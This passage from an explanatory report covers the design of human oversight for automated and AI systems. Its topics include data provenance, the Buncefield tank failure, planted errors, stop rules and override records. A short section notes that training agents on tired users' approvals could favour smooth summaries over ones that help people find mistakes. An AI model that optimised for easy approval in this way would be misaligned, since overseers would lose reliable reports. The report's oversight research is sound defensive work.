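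An ecological display can also distract people. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a trial by Jungk and colleagues in which everyone with the usual patient monitor recognised a case of blood loss, but three participants with the new display missed it. Eight participants stopped using the traditional monitor when they had the new one. The designers then interviewed anaesthetists and rearranged the screen, using eye-tracking data from the trial. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, written by researchers who build such displays, reports further usability problems and misconceptions. Companies therefore need to budget for analysis, training and trials with the display's users, as well as any missing sensors.

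### The source and age of each figure

A provenance display shows where a figure came from, when it was measured, and whether it is a reading, an estimate or an old value the system has kept. This lets an operator tell a fresh reading from an old one.

For a result that combines several inputs, the display should give the age of the oldest input that significantly affects it. If a balance uses two readings from the last ten seconds and one from three hours ago, "updated 10 seconds ago" is misleading because it describes only when the calculation ran, not how old the readings are.

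The evidence for provenance displays comes more from accidents than from controlled trials. The "Mile 0" figure at San Pedro Bay would have been less persuasive with its margin of error beside it, but nobody has shown how often such a label changes what operators do. Adding the label is easy, but it is harder to make every system along the way keep the time and origin of each reading when it averages, converts or merges the data. Operators may also stop reading labels if every figure has five of them, so designers might show the full record on request and highlight only figures that are old, estimated or in conflict.

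### The tank screen redesigned

The Buncefield supervisors could see the full display for only one tank at a time. On the night of the accident, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack with four others. If a supervisor had brought it forward, it would have shown a level below the alarm limits.

The table shows what a redesigned window could have displayed at 04:05, an hour after the gauge stuck. The tank could hold 6,000 cubic metres. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that the tank was filling at 550 cubic metres an hour and should have been full by 05:20, which implies that it held about 4,760 at 03:05. The table's other details are invented, and the example assumes that no petrol was leaving the tank.

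| Item | Figure | Source | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured contents | 4,760 m³ | Level gauge | Received 5 seconds ago, **unchanged for 60 minutes** |
| Flow in | 550 m³ an hour | Pipeline company's meter | 5 seconds |
| Flow out | 0 m³ an hour | Meters at the tanker loading bays | 5 seconds |
| Expected contents | 5,310 m³ | 03:05 level plus flow in, minus flow out | Calculated now |
| **Difference** | **550 m³ and growing** | Expected minus measured contents | Calculated now |
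| Time until full | 1 hour 15 minutes | Expected contents and current flow | Calculated now |

The first row needs two ages because a stuck gauge can keep sending new messages that repeat the same old level. The message's time stamp alone would not reveal the fault.

If the meters normally agree to within 50 cubic metres, the company could set an alarm for a difference of 100. At this flow, the alarm would have sounded about 11 minutes after the gauge stuck and two hours before the tank was full. Later versions of the depot's gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data.

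A constant level reading can be correct. If road tankers had been drawing off 550 cubic metres an hour, as much as was flowing in, the level would have stayed the same and matched the expected contents. The supervisor needs to know the flow out to tell this case from a stuck gauge. He also needs a current figure for the flow in, which rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion without the supervisors' knowledge. If the tank had room for another 140 cubic metres, that increase would cut the time until it was full from 15 minutes to nine.

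A growing difference would have shown the supervisor that he could no longer trust the level reading, although a faulty flow meter could also have caused the difference. He could have stopped the delivery while someone measured the tank another way.

The second row of this screen would have been the hardest to obtain. The supervisors had no access to the SCADA system of the pipeline that was filling the tank, because another company controlled it. The companies would have had to agree to share the flow data, however good the graphics were.

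### Explanations

Some systems give reasons for their conclusions, for instance by listing the factors that most influenced a score. This helps operators who cannot otherwise tell how the system reached its result. But an explanation based on the same faulty input repeats the error. At 04:05, the Buncefield system could have correctly reported that there was no alarm because the measured level was below the limit, but this would not have shown operators that the measurement was wrong.

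Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to check. For example, if a computer gives only the exit of a maze, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also draws its route, they can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall.

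Most decisions at work are harder to check than a path through a maze. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong, anchor operators' judgments and increase misplaced trust. The EDPS's example of clinicians misled by simple explanations of bad advice is consistent with this warning. Explanations also take time to read. They are most useful when they point the operator to something she can verify outside the system, such as the March payment that lowered a credit score.

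### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Having an operator record her own answer before she sees the machine's is meant to reduce anchoring and ensure that she looks at the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues add that auditors can later use the record of her answer.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this method in 2021, along with one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and another that made them ask for it. Their 199 online participants chose substitute ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy hard thinking.

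Later tests with medical staff have been less encouraging. In the heart-sound study, judging first brought no improvement. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read animals' X-rays with an AI's help. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing to an answer may therefore make people defend it instead of examining it.

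Judging first also gives up much of the time the machine was meant to save. It makes most sense for a small number of serious cases in which the operator can quickly settle a disagreement with the machine.

### Planted errors

A company can insert known errors into a system's output and count how many its operators catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that an operator who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. Because the company knows which errors it inserted, it can give operators and managers some of the feedback they usually lack.

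Planted errors can also make people more alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching simulated baggage images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. An operator who often meets planted errors may therefore catch more of the real ones. For the same reason, her score during a week with many planted errors will overstate how well she does in an ordinary week.

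Small tests are also imprecise. If an operator catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%.

When a company tests its oversight by planting a wrong total in a database, the result depends on the operators' screens as well as the operators. If every operator misses the error, the likely reason is that all their screens use that database, and retraining will not help. Before retraining anyone, the company should confirm that the operators had access to evidence that the total was wrong.

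The company must remove each planted error before anyone acts on it. This is easy with a baggage image, but planting errors is dangerous with a live valve or a child-protection report, where simulators and old cases are safer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted errors and look only for those.

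### Stopping safely when doubt remains

Under a stop rule, staff put the system into a safe state if they cannot explain a warning within a set time, even if they have not confirmed it. For a pipeline, this means closing the line, and for a benefit office, it may mean continuing to pay while staff investigate.

The rule has to work in practice. The screen at Buncefield had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it, and some supervisors did not know this. To stop the pipeline, they had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on a neighbouring site. At Marshall, staff got round the ten-minute limit by assuming that an exception applied. One way to prevent this is to require positive evidence before a restart, and approval from someone who is not on the shift.

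HSE relays industry advice that each safety alarm should have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". The instructions must also match the screen. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports an error rate of 4.25% in controlled tasks. It found that confusion was the largest category and that operators made errors even when they followed the correct steps. It attributes the errors to displays whose wording and layout differed from the procedure, so operators had to translate between the two. An overall error rate alone cannot establish this cause, but checking that a valve has the same name on the screen and in the procedure takes very little effort.

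Each unnecessary stop costs money, and some systems cannot stop safely. A Patriot crew that holds its fire may be hit, and a grid operator who restarts his computers cannot monitor the grid while they restart.

### Corrections that reach the source

When an operator finds an error, the system can send the correction, with the reason and evidence, to whoever maintains the original record. That person checks it and passes it on to everyone who used the old value. This lets the operator help correct the cause of a bad output, whereas an override changes only one case.

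The Buncefield supervisors had no reliable way to do this. They sometimes freed the stuck gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. This fixed the reading, but they did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Fixing each error separately left the common cause in place, as it did with Horizon's duplicate deliveries and Allegheny County's false zeros.

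When a rule is at fault, correcting records one at a time is slow. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) suggest letting the overseer of exam-grading software adjust the grading scheme, have the AI mark the tests again and immediately see how all the results change. A caseworker would need tighter limits, because a mistaken rule change could harm thousands of people.

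Wrong corrections also spread, so the system should keep the old value, show who changed it and let others dispute the change. Checking corrections takes staff time, often in a different organisation from the one that benefits.

### Records of overrides and their outcomes

An override record should contain what the screen showed, what the operator decided and why, and what later turned out to be true. It gives operators the feedback they miss when they never hear how a case ended, and managers can use it to find where the system often fails.

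The record also has to cover outputs that operators accepted. Suppose operators override 100 of 10,000 outputs, and 60 of those overrides (60%) prove right. The company then investigates 300 of the 9,900 accepted outputs, chosen at random, and finds six errors, which suggests about 198 errors among all the accepted outputs. The operators therefore caught 60 of roughly 258 errors, or 23%. The company could not have estimated that share from the override log alone.

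Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Either change may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. These signs are ambiguous, because an experienced reviewer may also work faster. They become even less reliable once staff know that managers track them, since reviewers can leave a file open longer than they need to. A company can keep paperwork from discouraging overrides by asking operators for reasons just as often when they accept an output as when they overrule it.

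### The overseer's job

All these tools depend on someone being willing and able to use them. Faas and colleagues held workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading, half in computer science and half in psychology. Each group of three had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had already marked, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They could not finish, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. They thought it better to check only selected work, such as answers given zero or full marks, or the work of students who would fail on the AI's marks. One participant who looked for marks the AI had wrongly awarded felt bad about taking them away from students, while another was more satisfied looking for marks the AI had missed. How an organisation defines the task can therefore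 affect which errors people look for.

The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful, and talk to others. Faas and colleagues combined these needs with a theory of work design into 12 considerations for designers. One example is a screen with a button to change a mark but none to accept it, so that the overseer doesn't feel obliged to review every answer. Another is a list that puts the AI's least certain answers first. An overseer who relied on that list could miss mistakes the AI made with high confidence, so they would also need to check a random sample. Some groups wanted a chatty AI colleague, but Faas and colleagues warn that this may increase bias. The workshops explored what a few people wanted, and the resulting designs were paper sketches. They were not tested to see whether they would help anyone catch more errors.

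Even a well-designed job may wear down the skills it needs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is happening with AI agents, whose users must follow long plans and approve each step. As approvals become routine, people pay less attention, and as the agent does more of the work, they get less practice. Developers may then use these approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired users approve smooth summaries more readily, training could favour those over summaries that help people find mistakes.

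Their measures fall into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Record a judgement first; require verification before a consequential step |
| Choice of decisions | Limit what the agent may do alone; review related actions together |
| Monitoring | Planted errors, override patterns, audits |
| Training | Regular practice without AI; learning to notice one's own fatigue |
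| Workload | Breaks, rotation, shifts |
| Roles | Qualified overseers who gain nothing from approving |

Regular practice without AI addresses Bainbridge's point that skill fades without use, but the organisation has to accept slower work while staff practise. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the user tries to keep up. The difference is real, but it does not establish how quickly oversight skills decline or which of these measures would slow the decline. Spatola reports that in his own research, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use, not only when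 the system is new.

### When overriding makes results worse

People who can overrule a good system often make its results worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse on decision tasks but better on tasks that involved creating content.

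In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied real decisions by American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with most of these overrides no better than chance, and that the other 10% did better. These are estimates because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

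Both studies also contain evidence in favour of overrides. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone. Some of the bail judges improved on their algorithm, and call workers in Allegheny County improved on theirs when its scores were too low.

Whether overrides help depends partly on how often the system is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides improve accuracy if:

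share of wrong outputs × share of those that operators overrule > share of right outputs × share of those that operators overrule

Suppose that operators overrule 60% of wrong outputs and only 5% of right ones. The results for 10,000 decisions would be:

| System's error rate | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 490 | 370 more errors |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 150 fewer errors |
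| 40% | 2,400 | 300 | 2,100 fewer errors |

The same careful operators make results worse when the system is accurate and much better when it is poor. The first row also shows why an operator whose independent reading disagrees with an accurate system should look for further evidence before overruling it.

Harm matters as well as accuracy, because the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful. If a wrong output in the first row does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the 120 corrections prevent as much harm as 1,200 mistaken overrides would cause, which outweighs the harm from the 490 mistaken overrides.

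Letting operators overrule the system is worthwhile when they can get relevant information it lacks, when it is often wrong in the cases they would question, or when a mistaken override does much less harm than an uncorrected system error. If none of these conditions holds, it is better to let operators pause a case or refer it to someone with more evidence. An organisation can use its override records to check which conditions hold, and should check again whenever the system or its data change.

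It also has to make sure operators do not suffer for using the right. At Buncefield, staff understood that they had to prioritize the pipelines they did not control, because slowing or stopping one could bring the company a financial penalty.
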